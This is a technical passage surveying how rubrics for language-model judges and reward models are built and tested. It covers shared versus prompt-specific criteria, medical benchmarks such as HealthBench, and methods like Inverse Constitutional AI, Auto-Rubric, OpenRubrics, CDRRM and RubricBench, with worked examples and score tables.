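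Chatbot Arena voters had no fixed rubric, and their standards rose as models improved. By Chen and colleagues' ratings, a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical model from May 2023. Yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end. The team could distinguish improvements in the models from stricter voting only because some models had stayed the same. When they used votes on other unchanged pairs to correct for the rising standards, the average upward trend for an individual model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer can use an old rubric in a similar way by continuing to run it alongside the new one.

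## Could one fixed set of criteria serve many tasks?

If 30 well-chosen criteria could score any medical answer, physicians could write them once, and the cost of their work would no longer grow with the number of prompts. The question also matters for inferred rubrics, which are often small sets of criteria that a judge applies to many prompts.

### A theorem against fixed rubrics

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024) proved in *CARMO* that for any finite set of criteria, there is some "true reward," meaning some measure of how good answers really are, that has zero correlation with every weighted sum of those criteria. The best prediction the rubric can give for that reward is the same average score for every answer.

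Suppose, for example, that a patient asks a chatbot about switching blood thinners, and the chatbot gives one of four equally likely answers. The rubric has two criteria, and the true reward is 1 for a safe plan and −1 for a dangerous one.

| Answer | Stops the old drug | Starts the new drug | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch drugs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop the old drug only | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Take both drugs | 0 | 1 | −1 |
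| Stay on the old drug | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the criteria have weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>, the safe answers score *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> and 0, while the dangerous ones score *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>. Both pairs have the same average. The true reward averages zero, so its covariance with the score is

$$\frac{(w_1+w_2)-w_1-w_2+0}{4}=0$$

No choice of weights helps, and adding a constant to every score changes nothing.

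The general proof treats each criterion as a vector, with one number for every possible combination of a prompt and an answer. The weighted sums of *n* criteria, plus a constant, span at most *n* + 1 dimensions. If there are more than *n* + 1 combinations, at least one direction is at right angles to all of these sums, and a reward that points in this direction is uncorrelated with all of them. In the example, the four answers give four dimensions. The two criteria and the constant take up three, and the true reward lies along the fourth.

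### What the theorem leaves open

The proof starts from the criteria and constructs a reward that they fail to capture. That reward may not be one anyone wants, and many rewards built this way would look like random noise. Gupta and colleagues present the theorem as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as a refutation of fixed criteria in real settings. In their survey, Chen and colleagues go much further, concluding that a fixed rubric's chance of staying aligned with the true reward "approaches zero" as tasks become more diverse. The theorem doesn't support this, because it assigns no probabilities to rewards.

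Adding the criterion "Leaves the patient on exactly one blood thinner" also fixes the example. Its values are (1, 0, 0, 1), and doubling them and subtracting 1 from each gives the true reward exactly.

Even the original two criteria would be enough if the scoring didn't have to be a weighted sum. If *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are the two verdicts, the formula 1 − 2*c*<sub>1</sub> − 2*c*<sub>2</sub> + 4*c*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub> gives the right reward for all four answers. A judge can also consider combinations informally. *Rubrics as Rewards* compared adding up points with having the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall rating. The overall rating produced the best results, but the experiment did not test whether combinations of criteria were the reason.

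Another limit of the theorem is that it treats a criterion as a fixed rule for scoring an answer to a prompt. But what meets a general criterion such as "recommends the correct dose" changes from prompt to prompt, and the judge has to know the correct dose each time. A shared rubric may therefore be limited more by the judge's knowledge than by the number of criteria.

The theorem also gives no reason to prefer inferred rubrics, because an inferred rubric that nobody updates is as finite as an expert-written one. Gupta and colleagues favor having a language model write new criteria for each prompt, but they only conjecture informally that this avoids the problem. If the procedure for writing and applying the criteria is fixed, its final score is a single function of the prompt and the answer, and some reward is uncorrelated with that function too. The case for prompt-specific criteria therefore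 has to rest on experiments.

### Compressing HealthBench into 29 criteria

Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt at a shared rubric in *Health-SCORE*. They worked with HealthBench's "health data tasks," such as turning a description of a visit into a structured note, because leading models did worst on these. Software grouped the physicians' criteria by meaning, and domain experts corrected the groups. The team then wrote one general criterion for each group. For example, criteria about preserving a patient's details and not making up laboratory results became a single ban on inventing clinical information.

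This produced 29 shared criteria. Two experts checked a sample of the groupings over several weeks, whereas the physicians had worked on HealthBench for 11 months. The method still depended on the physicians' work, so it mainly saves money on later prompts.

During training, a language model rates each of the 29 criteria for relevance to the prompt and keeps the most relevant, 11.5 on average. The policy gains a point for each desirable criterion it meets and loses one for each fault, and the reward is the average of these points. The team tested the trained models against the physicians' original, instance-specific rubrics. The table gives scores for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

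| Criteria | Score on health data tasks |
|---|---|
| One generic instruction to be helpful | 0.278 |
| Generated rubric for each prompt | 0.321 |
| Health-SCORE, relevant criteria only | 0.345 |
| Health-SCORE, all 29 criteria | 0.051 |

Yang and colleagues describe training with Health-SCORE as competitive with training on the physicians' own rubrics. Health-SCORE also did better than rubrics that a model generated for each prompt, so prompt-specific criteria are not always better than shared ones.

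But using all 29 criteria on every prompt was much worse than using a single generic instruction, because some of the criteria are wrong for most medical questions. One requires the layout of a standard clinical note, and another requires the answer to "provide a combination therapy." In the successful version of Health-SCORE, a model assembles a different rubric for each prompt from the fixed list.

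The test may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the 29 criteria seem to draw partly on the rubrics used for testing. The experts checked 500 groupings, 10% of the total, so the software must have sorted about 5,000 criteria, roughly the number in all 477 conversations on health data tasks. Such overlap can't explain the result on CSEDB, a Chinese medical benchmark with a different kind of rubric, where Health-SCORE also came out ahead for both sizes of model that the team trained.

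Compression also discarded information. The team removed some criteria as too specific to one case and gave the rest equal weight in training, so the penalty for missing an emergency is no larger than the penalty for formatting a note badly.

Another experiment suggests which qualities a fixed set of criteria can improve. The team put the selected criteria into GPT-5's instructions, without any training, and scored its answers on the physicians' rubrics. The score for context awareness, which includes noticing that important information is missing, rose from 0.23 to 0.50. Accuracy rose only from 0.64 to 0.69 and completeness from 0.57 to 0.59. A general reminder can get a model to ask about missing information, but a reminder to be complete doesn't identify the diagnosis it has overlooked.

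### Adding the details back

A shared list can also be used to generate criteria for each question. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with 7,034 medical questions, each with two answers. Physicians chose the better answer, GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric from the answers and their choice, and physicians corrected the draft. The team then condensed the corrected rubrics into 119 principles, sorted by the urgency of the situation, the uncertainty involved, the user's expertise and the type of task. For a new question, GPT-5.1 finds the principles that apply, about 23 on average, and turns them into 7 to 20 concrete criteria.

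The physicians' work cost about $15,000. After that, the team could write rubrics for 16,872 more questions without paying physicians for each one. The table compares small models trained with the different rubrics. The last two columns come from LLMEval-Med, a separate medical test.

| Training rubrics | HealthBench | Medical reasoning | Medical language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.6 | 39.2 | 49.8 |
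| Physician-corrected, 7,034 questions | 51.0 | 46.1 | 55.9 |
| From principles, same questions | 51.1 | 42.2 | 52.6 |
| From principles, with 16,872 more questions | 52.9 | 44.7 | 55.4 |

On HealthBench, the rubrics built from principles did as well as the physician-corrected ones. They were about four points worse on reasoning, where a good answer depends more on the particular case, but training on many more questions closed most of that gap. A developer with a limited budget may therefore get more use from many slightly worse rubrics than from a few excellent ones.

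### Do judges choose better with specific criteria?

Training results depend on many things besides the rubric. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested the rubric's effect on judging more directly. Judges of several sizes had to tell good answers to HealthBench questions from bad ones. They worked with no rubric, with five broad criteria such as accuracy and completeness, with 37 criteria shared across many questions, or with the physicians' criteria for the individual question.

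The judges were most accurate with the question-specific criteria, but they were also more accurate with the 37 shared criteria than with no rubric. Coarse criteria often led to ties because the judges decided that both answers met them. The ties were also partly due to the scoring, since five equally weighted yes-or-no criteria allow only six different scores. Judges that graded accuracy on a ten-point scale would probably have produced fewer ties.

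The way the team made the bad answers also favored specific criteria. The good answers came from physicians, while the bad ones came from a language model that answered the question while following criteria written for other, randomly chosen questions. Such an answer may well be clear and sensible but miss the point of the question, a fault that broad criteria overlook. The advantage of specific criteria might have been smaller if the bad answers had been on topic but rude or badly organized.

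The training experiments in *Rubrics as Rewards* point in the same direction. A fixed list with items such as "response contains correct information" worked less well as a reward than rubrics a model had generated for each prompt. But that model had seen a reference answer, so its rubrics contained facts as well as being more specific. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, to avoid overcorrection. The generated criterion includes the figure of 150, whereas a judge with the generic list would have to know it. (If the reference answer is wrong, the specific criterion is wrong too, and a knowledgeable judge would do better with the generic one.)

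Writing specific criteria doesn't always require expert knowledge. *ARES* (2026), which also studies generated rubrics, found that question-specific criteria helped most on tasks whose requirements vary a lot, such as instructions about length, keywords and format. The user states these requirements in the prompt, so a model can easily copy them into a rubric.

### Which qualities can a shared rubric cover?

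A shared criterion works well when the judge can check it using only the prompt and the answer. Health-SCORE's ban on invented information is one example. When a user described a child's earache and asked for a structured note, the original model added signs of a swollen eardrum that the user hadn't mentioned, while the trained model kept to the facts it had. A judge needs no knowledge of ear infections to see this. The same is true of criteria about asking for missing details, following the requested format and answering at the reader's level.

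Shared criteria are less reliable when they refer to something outside the text. Another of the 29 criteria requires "the correct differential diagnoses" (the conditions that could explain the symptoms) without naming them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern with other kinds of text, including student essays. Automated judges came closest to human raters when a criterion described something visible in the text and did worse when its meaning seemed to depend on what the raters knew beforehand. The study could not establish that this was the cause. If it was, better-informed judges should be able to use more of the shared criteria.

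*L2-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems for language teaching, combines shared and task-specific criteria. Some shared criteria, such as suitability for the learner's age, apply to every task, and others apply to every task that requires a particular teaching skill. A shared criterion may require students to practice the language that the lesson covers, and a task-specific one then specifies that language, such as a particular tense.

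A developer can find out which criteria need such details by changing one fact in the prompt. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ in a single detail, such as whether a patient is 40 or 60. If the right answer changes, a rubric for that prompt has to take age into account. A ban on inventing test results would apply to both patients.

Criteria for a category of task and criteria for an exact instruction can partly replace each other. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) tested judges of AI agents that operate software through its screen, using one rubric of each kind. Removing either rubric lowered the judge's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on a scale of 100, by 2.0 points, and removing both lowered it by 5.9. Each rubric on its own therefore provided about two thirds of the benefit.

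For a new field, it therefore seems reasonable to have experts write the shared criteria once and let a model choose the relevant ones and fill in details from each prompt. Experts would still have to supply facts that neither the prompt nor the judge provides, such as a safe dose or a local legal deadline. This work would still grow with the number of prompts, but more slowly than if experts wrote every rubric from scratch.

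## How are criteria extracted from preference pairs?

Health-SCORE and ClinAlign, which extend physicians' work to more prompts, start from criteria that physicians wrote or corrected. A developer may have no such criteria, only a record of which answers people preferred. The task is then to find a short list of written criteria that a judge can use to reproduce those preferences.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, gave an early general statement of this task. The name refers to constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic in which a model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis and colleagues start from the judgments and look for the list. Their principles are criteria, and their constitution is a shared rubric. They write the problem as

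$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\,p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{with at most } n \text{ criteria in } c$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* stands for the recorded preferences and *p<sub>M</sub>*(*c*) for the choices the judge *M* makes using the list *c*. Agreement between the two is the judge's preference accuracy. The limit *n* matters because an unlimited list could record the answer to every pair ("for the question about insulin, choose the second reply"). The formula is also specific to one judge, so a list that works well for that judge may work less well for another.

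### Why ordinary training doesn't apply

Developers train a reward model in small steps. At each step, the software calculates the gradient, which is how the fit to the recorded choices would change if each parameter rose slightly. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that improves the fit.

A sentence such as "explains why she needs insulin" can't be adjusted in such small steps. Swapping one word may leave the judge's verdict unchanged or reverse it. Trying every possible sentence is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about 10<sup>47</sup> strings of ten words.

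Developers usually have a language model propose criteria, then test them against the preference pairs. Gradients are useful once there are numbers to adjust. For example, *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) fits a weight to each criterion in a bank and picks the relevant criteria for each prompt. Developers can also use gradients to train the model that writes the criteria.

### Inverse Constitutional AI: propose many criteria, keep the ones that predict

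The algorithm of Findeis and colleagues, ICAI for short, has five steps:

1. A language model reads one pair, with the preferred answer marked, and proposes several criteria that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output."
2. Because the model treats each pair separately, it proposes nearly the same criterion many times. An embedding model turns each criterion into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups the vectors that lie close together.
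3. The software picks one criterion at random from each group and drops the others.
4. A judge applies each remaining criterion to the pairs. For each pair, it reports whether the criterion favors the first answer, favors the second or doesn't apply.
5. The software discards criteria that don't help to predict the recorded choices, along with those that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct verdicts minus wrong ones and keeps the top *n*.

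*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) includes a prompt for the first step, with instructions for the model to find the concrete differences between the two answers and then generalize them to other situations. These aims partly conflict. A criterion that stays close to the pair may apply to nothing else, while a very general one, such as "be helpful," applies everywhere but separates few answers.

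The ranking rule in the last step also affects which criteria survive. Findeis and colleagues tested possible biases on PRISM, a collection of conversations rated by people with diverse backgrounds. Out of every 100 pairs, the criterion "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to about 97, picking the preferred answer in 56 and the rejected one in 41. A criterion that favors numbered lists applied to only 18 and picked the preferred answer in 13. The length criterion ranks higher by correct verdicts minus wrong ones (15 against 8), although the list criterion was right more often when it applied.

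*Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a variant that ranks criteria by how often they are right when they apply, which would put the numbered lists first, with 72% against 58%. It also replaces the random pick from each group with a summary of the five criteria closest to the group's center, which should make the result depend less on luck. Either ranking rule can still select criteria like these two, which predict people's choices but few developers would want to reward.

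### Does the information come from the pairs?

A judge may already share most people's preferences, so it might score as well without inferred criteria as with them. To rule this out, Findeis and colleagues tested ICAI on preferences that no model would have by default. One set of 30 pairs followed three invented rules, namely to prefer cats over dogs, green over blue and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The inferred criteria were often close to the real rules, and a judge that used them reproduced the choices better than one without them.

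A harder test used AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 answer pairs, each judged by four people. The team reversed every label, so that the worse answer counted as the preferred one, then inferred criteria from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels on 27% of the pairs without the criteria and 66% with them. GPT-4o would not favor the worse answer on its own, so most of this increase must come from the pairs used to infer the criteria.

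The recovery was incomplete, since reversing each of the unaided judge's verdicts would have reached about 73%. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed labels even with the criteria GPT-4o had inferred, so a weaker judge may be unable to follow criteria that contradict its usual verdicts. Anthropic's Claude models could use GPT-4o's criteria, with some loss in performance.

On the original labels, the inferred criteria did about as well as the unaided judge, and their benefit there was that a person could read them. Some lists favored verbose or redundant answers, which the annotators probably did not consciously choose to reward. Findeis and colleagues stress that a criterion can predict people's choices without being the reason for them, and that different lists may explain the same data equally well.

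The method is more naturally used on preferences that differ between people than on reversed labels. The team inferred three criteria for each of two Chatbot Arena users, using 9 votes from one and 12 from the other. Each user's list improved the judge's predictions for that user but not for the other. The team had too few votes to set any aside for testing, so the lists may partly reflect chance patterns in the data.

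The team also removed parts of the algorithm to see which mattered. Dropping the tests and the filter hurt performance most, and the judge then did no better than chance on reversed labels. Removing duplicate criteria had mixed effects. Repeating a criterion sometimes helped, perhaps because it made the judge more likely to apply a criterion it tended not to follow.

### Auto-Rubric: check each criterion, then keep a varied set

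Xie and colleagues, whose paper was first titled *Auto-Rubric* (2025), test criteria at an earlier stage. A language model, Qwen3-32B, proposes criteria for a preference pair and then uses them to judge that pair. If it picks the rejected answer, it gets the failed criteria back with feedback and writes new ones, for up to ten rounds.

On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, the first attempt recovered the preference for 86.1% of pairs. This rose to 92.7% after two revisions and 95.8% by the end. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the judgments, the figure rose from 93.9% to 99.2%. GPT-4's choices are probably more consistent than people's and so easier to explain. These figures measure how well criteria explain the pair they came from, which is much easier than predicting a new one. Some of the increase may be luck, since the judge's verdicts vary and each failed pair gets several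 more tries.

This stage produces a large pool of overlapping criteria. To choose a small and varied set from it, Xie and colleagues use a quantity called the coding rate:

$$C=\frac{1}{2}\ln\det\left(I+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2|R|}E^{\top}E\right)$$

*R* is the set of criteria and |*R*| is their number. *E* is the matrix whose columns are the criteria's embedding vectors, *I* is the identity matrix, and *ε* is a constant that controls how much small differences in meaning count. If every vector has length 1, each entry of *E*<sup>⊤</sup>*E* is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The determinant grows as the vectors spread out.

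Take *ε*² = 0.5. A single criterion gives

$$C=\frac{1}{2}\ln\left(1+\frac{1}{0.5}\right)=\frac{1}{2}\ln 3\approx 0.549$$

With two criteria, *ε*²|*R*| equals 1. If the cosine between them is *a*, then

$$C=\frac{1}{2}\ln\det\begin{pmatrix}2&a\\a&2\end{pmatrix}=\frac{1}{2}\ln(4-a^2)$$

If the second criterion exactly duplicates the first, *a* = 1 and the coding rate stays at 0.549. If it is at right angles to the first, *a* = 0 and the rate rises to ½ ln 4, or 0.693. If the two mostly overlap, with *a* = 0.8, the rate rises only to 0.606.

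In a larger set, a duplicate can even do harm. Adding a third criterion that repeats one of the two unrelated ones lowers the rate from 0.693 to 0.679, because the formula divides by the number of criteria. (The team set *ε* itself to 0.5, so its *ε*² is 0.25. One criterion then scores 0.805 and two unrelated ones score 1.099, but a duplicate still adds nothing to a single criterion.)

Finding the best possible set of criteria would take too long, so the software starts with an empty set and keeps adding whichever criterion raises the rate most. It processes the pairs in batches of ten and stops when the gain is below 0.002 twice in a row. On HelpSteer3 this happened after seven batches, or 70 of the dataset's 4,626 pairs.

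The coding rate measures variety, not quality. ICAI tests each criterion on many pairs, but Auto-Rubric only requires that a set of criteria explain the one pair it came from. An odd criterion that fits only one pair could therefore be kept, and would be more likely to be selected because it lies far from all the others.

The last step may correct some of this. A language model organizes the selected criteria under five headings: factual accuracy, compliance with the user's requirements, clarity, coverage, and fidelity to the story or context. The team's published version has 20 checks, four under each heading, and several of them combine multiple requirements. Most of the checks would appear in any editor's guidelines. Those under the story heading are more distinctive and include staying in character during role-play, presumably because the pairs came from general chatbot use.

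*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies the same sequence to a judge that can look at images. The method writes criteria from preference pairs, verifies them and then organizes them.

### What did 70 pairs achieve?

Xie and colleagues tested their rubric on RewardBench2, a benchmark for judges and reward models. Most of its questions have one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing would score about 25%. With the rubric, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 80.91%. A Skywork reward model built from Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million preference pairs scored 78.20%.

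The 70 pairs can account for at most 6.5 points of the judge's score, because Qwen3-8B already scores 74.37% without a rubric, owing to its earlier training. The result therefore doesn't show that 70 pairs can replace 26 million. The judge also reasons before it answers and takes a majority vote over ten attempts, whereas a reward model produces its score in one pass. Finally, the comparison depends on the choice of reward model, since another Skywork model of similar size, built on Llama, scored 86.50%.

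Besides the unaided judge, Xie and colleagues tried two other sensible baselines, ICAI and a ready-made judging prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark. The prompt involves no preference pairs. The table gives scores on RewardBench2.

| Judge | No rubric | Arena-Hard prompt | ICAI | Auto-Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.37 | 78.93 | 79.73 | 80.91 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.30 | 84.02 | 83.43 | 81.66 |
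| Qwen3-32B | 75.55 | 83.22 | 82.57 | 82.27 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.78 | 86.11 | 87.45 | 86.46 |
| GPT-4o | 72.00 | 74.10 | 75.01 | 78.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.70 | 84.99 | 86.22 | 86.90 |

With the two middle-sized Qwen judges, the ready-made prompt beat both sets of inferred criteria. But averaged over four benchmarks, Auto-Rubric beat that prompt with every Qwen judge, by 0.8 to 3.3 points. ICAI's average was within a point of Auto-Rubric's for three of the four Qwen judges, so Auto-Rubric's more elaborate selection seems to give only a modest advantage over ICAI, the older method.

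Other experiments in the paper support a similar reading. Qwen3-32B, used as the judge, scored 75.55% with no rubric, 79.11% with criteria chosen at random from the pool, and 82.27% with criteria selected by coding rate. Random selection therefore gave about half of the improvement. With criteria from a single attempt, without revision, the judge scored 79.84%.

Written criteria helped more than raw examples. When the team put five preference pairs in the prompt instead of a rubric, Qwen3-8B scored 72.57%, lower than its score with neither.

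### A reminder or new information?

An inferred rubric can help a judge by supplying information about what people want or by prompting it to make checks it can already do. Much of Auto-Rubric's benefit seems to come from the second.

With the rubric, Qwen3-32B's score on RewardBench2's factual accuracy questions rose from 65.68% to 74.53%. The judge has to verify names, numbers and dates from its own knowledge, because the rubric contains no facts about those questions. In one coding task, the heading about the user's requirements led the judge to detect that a function returned the wrong type of value, an error it had missed without the rubric.

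A rubric helps little if the judge lacks the underlying ability. The same rubric raised the older Llama 3.1 8B's score only from 43.80% to 45.36%. *Auto-Rubric* describes the method as multiplying a judge's ability instead of replacing it.

The source of the preferences also made little difference. Qwen3-8B scored 80.91% with criteria from human judgments and 80.54% with criteria from GPT-4's. When the team repeated the whole process five times with different pairs, the results varied by only about 0.4 points. This stability suggests that the criteria mostly express standards that Qwen3-32B would have proposed anyway. One way to test this would be to have the same model write five headings without seeing any pairs and give those to the judge.

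Preference data should matter more where the judge's own standards are wrong or incomplete. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) reports a test of inferred criteria on five datasets, in which a judge counted how many criteria each answer met and picked the answer with more. The judge's preference accuracy averaged 80.6% with the criteria and 77.3% without them. On a dataset about secure code, the gain was 21.7 points. The gains across all five datasets sum to only 16.5 points (5 × 3.3), so accuracy on the other four must have fallen by more than a point on average. A large gain on secure code is plausible because a vulnerable program can look as good as a safe one.

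### OpenRubrics: train a model to write the rubric

ICAI and Auto-Rubric each produce a single list of criteria for all prompts, so they have the same limits as other shared criteria. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses preference pairs to train a model that writes a new rubric for each prompt.

A larger model first reads a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer (or a longer ranked list), then writes two kinds of criteria. "Hard rules" restate the user's explicit requirements, such as a word limit. "Principles" describe more general qualities that make the preferred answer better. The instructions forbid any criterion that mentions a specific name, number or fact, so if the preferred answer is better because it cites a certain study, the model has to write something like "supports its claims with evidence."

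A judge then applies the rubric to the answers. If the judge doesn't pick the preferred answer, the team discards the rubric. For a ranked list, the judge must get at least half of the comparisons right using the rubric, and the team keeps only the correct comparisons.

The surviving rubrics become training data for two copies of Qwen3-8B. The first learns to write a rubric from the prompt alone, and the second learns to compare two answers using the rubric. The first model doesn't need preference pairs for a new prompt because it has already learned from pairs on other prompts. Its rubrics are near the border between inferred and generated ones, because it receives the same input as a model that generates rubrics, but preference data shaped its training.

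One test prompt asks for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. The trained writer listed the paragraph limit as a hard rule and added principles such as original expressions and a consistent tone. Two other judges chose the longer answer, which broke the limit. The trained judge checked the limit first and chose the shorter one. The example demonstrates a rubric's value well, but the decisive criterion was in the prompt, so finding it required no preference data.

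The trained pair of models averaged 70.1% across a set of judging benchmarks, or 73.0% with a majority vote over five attempts. An untrained Qwen3-8B that both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers averaged 57.7%. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to their method of making and filtering rubrics, but the comparison changes both the rubric writer and the judge, so it can't show how much each contributed.

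The team made its training data with two larger models, GPT-4.1 mini as the writer and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge. When these two models did the whole task themselves, without preference labels, they averaged 71.3%. Some of the small models' improvement may therefore come from imitating larger models rather than from the preferences.

Many of those preferences came from reward models rather than people. For the medical and scientific prompts, the team had several models write answers and used two existing reward models to pick the best and the worst. The resulting criteria therefore reflect what those reward models score highly, which may differ from what doctors or scientists would prefer. As judges on HealthBench, the trained models still scored 68.3%, against 51.8% for the untrained Qwen3-8B.

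The filter has a side effect on the judge, which learns only from rubrics that led to the right verdict and gets no practice in doubting a bad one. *C2* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the training data include both helpful and misleading rubrics. Its experiments show why this could matter. A reward model that already reasoned before judging did worse when it also used rubrics it had written itself. (Those were generated rubrics, not inferred ones.)

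### CDRRM: examine both answers before writing criteria

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), from a different team, argues that rubrics like those in OpenRubrics are too long. Most of the rubrics the team examined had at least seven criteria. When the team deleted a few criteria at random and retrained the judge, accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points, so many of the criteria seem to have been redundant.

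CDRRM adds an analysis step before writing the rubric. A large model examines each answer on whichever of eight dimensions apply, including factual accuracy, completeness, format and safety. For every strength or fault it finds, the model must quote a passage from the answer and name the part of the user's request that makes the point relevant. It then uses both sets of findings to write the smallest rubric that separates the two answers. As in OpenRubrics, the team keeps the rubric only if a judge using it picks the preferred answer.

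The model is instructed to base the rubric on the findings and not on any label marking the better answer, so the recorded preference seems to matter mainly in the final check. If people preferred an answer for a reason the model didn't notice, the rubric will probably fail that check and drop out of the data, and the reason will be lost.

The team trained a Qwen3-8B rubric writer on 3,000 such examples. The table shows an untrained Qwen3-8B judge's average accuracy on three benchmarks and its accuracy on one of them, RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge detects subtle errors and avoids favoring responses for their attractive formatting.

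| Help for the judge | Average of three | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 74.7 |
| Rubric writer trained without the examination step | 79.0 | 75.0 |
| CDRRM | 85.8 | 86.1 |

Training the judge as well raised the average to 87.0. The rubric writer needed little data. With 1,000 examples the average was already 85.6, and with 12,000 it was 86.0.

The examination step clearly helped in this setup, but the judge's prompt turned off extended reasoning. Xie and colleagues left reasoning on and measured 86.90% on RM-Bench for Qwen3-8B with no rubric. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but a good rubric may provide much the same benefit as letting the judge reason before answering.

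CDRRM also has an advantage over OpenRubrics because it gives the rubric writer both answers when the rubric is written, though not the label showing which one people preferred. In one example, the user wants an executive summary of a company, and the longer answer breaks off mid-sentence. The rubric requires a complete summary that isn't cut off. Few people would think of this criterion from the prompt alone.

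A rubric writer that sees the answers can also end up doing the judge's job of deciding which is better. For example, one prompt asks for the radius of four equal circles that surround a circle of radius 1, and the rubric requires the correct final value, 1 + √2. To write this rubric, the model had to solve the problem or recognize the right solution among the answers, so the judge only had to compare results.

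A rubric for two particular answers is also less reusable. If a policy in training writes eight answers to one prompt, OpenRubrics needs one rubric for all of them, which the developer can store for later. CDRRM would need a separate rubric for each of the 28 possible pairs.

### What each method needs and produces

The method also determines how much a person can check in advance. Someone can read Auto-Rubric's 20 checks in a few minutes and remove a bad one before any judge uses it. OpenRubrics and CDRRM generate new criteria for every prompt or pair, so a person can only read a sample, and a lasting correction may require retraining the model that writes them.

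The data column gives the amounts from the main experiments. *CDRRM* puts the size of the OpenRubrics dataset at 35,600 samples.

| Method | Preference data | One rubric covers | What is trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAI | 65 pairs | All prompts | Nothing |
| Auto-Rubric | 70 pairs | All prompts | Nothing |
| OpenRubrics | Dataset of about 35,600 samples | One prompt | Rubric writer and judge |
| CDRRM | 3,000 pairs for the writer, 3,000 for the judge | One pair of answers | Rubric writer, and optionally the judge |

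## Do machine-made rubrics judge as well as human-written ones?

ICAI, Auto-Rubric, OpenRubrics and CDRRM can all help a judge predict people's choices, but most of the benchmarks behind these results contain no human-written rubrics to compare with. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides that comparison. It contains 1,147 preference pairs from existing datasets, with a human-written rubric for each prompt. Two annotators independently listed criteria without seeing either answer, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping only the criteria that had consensus. Most of the rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria. The nine annotators were practitioners and PhD candidates who knew the fields, which include chat, coding, science and safety.

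The pairs are deliberately hard. The team kept a pair if the prompt had many requirements, if the rejected answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident in tone, or if judge models made several reasoning errors about it. An unaided judge can therefore score below the 50% expected from random guessing. The table gives preference accuracy for the same judges with different rubrics.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own generated rubric | Human rubric |
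|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Human-written rubrics beat generated ones by 22 to 28 points with every judge. They also helped human evaluators, who, on a sample of 100 pairs, picked the preferred answer 92% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 61% with Gemini-generated ones. The gap would probably be smaller on an ordinary sample of pairs, because the team looked for cases where judges go wrong.

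These results apply to rubrics that a model generates from the prompt, not to rubrics inferred from preference data. This includes Auto-Rubric's result of 56.8%. Zhang and colleagues list Auto-Rubric as a prompting method that derives criteria from the instruction, and they mention no preference pairs from which it could have inferred them. Their version produced an average of 13.2 criteria per prompt, whereas the original produces one list for all prompts. They ran OpenRubrics in a similar way, with a written prompt in place of the trained rubric writer.

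### What do the generated rubrics get wrong?

Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria themselves, using a language model to check whether each generated criterion tested the same thing as a human one, with the same scope. Depending on the prompting method, the generated rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human one. CheckEval, the method that recovered the most, starts from broad criteria that people wrote.

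The paper calls the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which seems too harsh. The OpenRubrics prompt produced about 15 criteria per rubric, so if the human rubric has five, about two thirds of the generated criteria will match nothing even when all five are covered, unless some are repeats. The low recovery rate is a more serious problem.

One prompt asks for Java code that converts SQL database queries to MongoDB's format and handles "all the cases." The human rubric requires the answer to acknowledge that this is unrealistic, define which queries it supports and write code for those. The generated rubric requires a particular software library and design pattern, and it treats "all the cases" as a real requirement. The generated rubric favors answer A, which claims to handle everything but converts only some queries, while the human rubric favors answer B, which acknowledges its limits and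 handles a subset.

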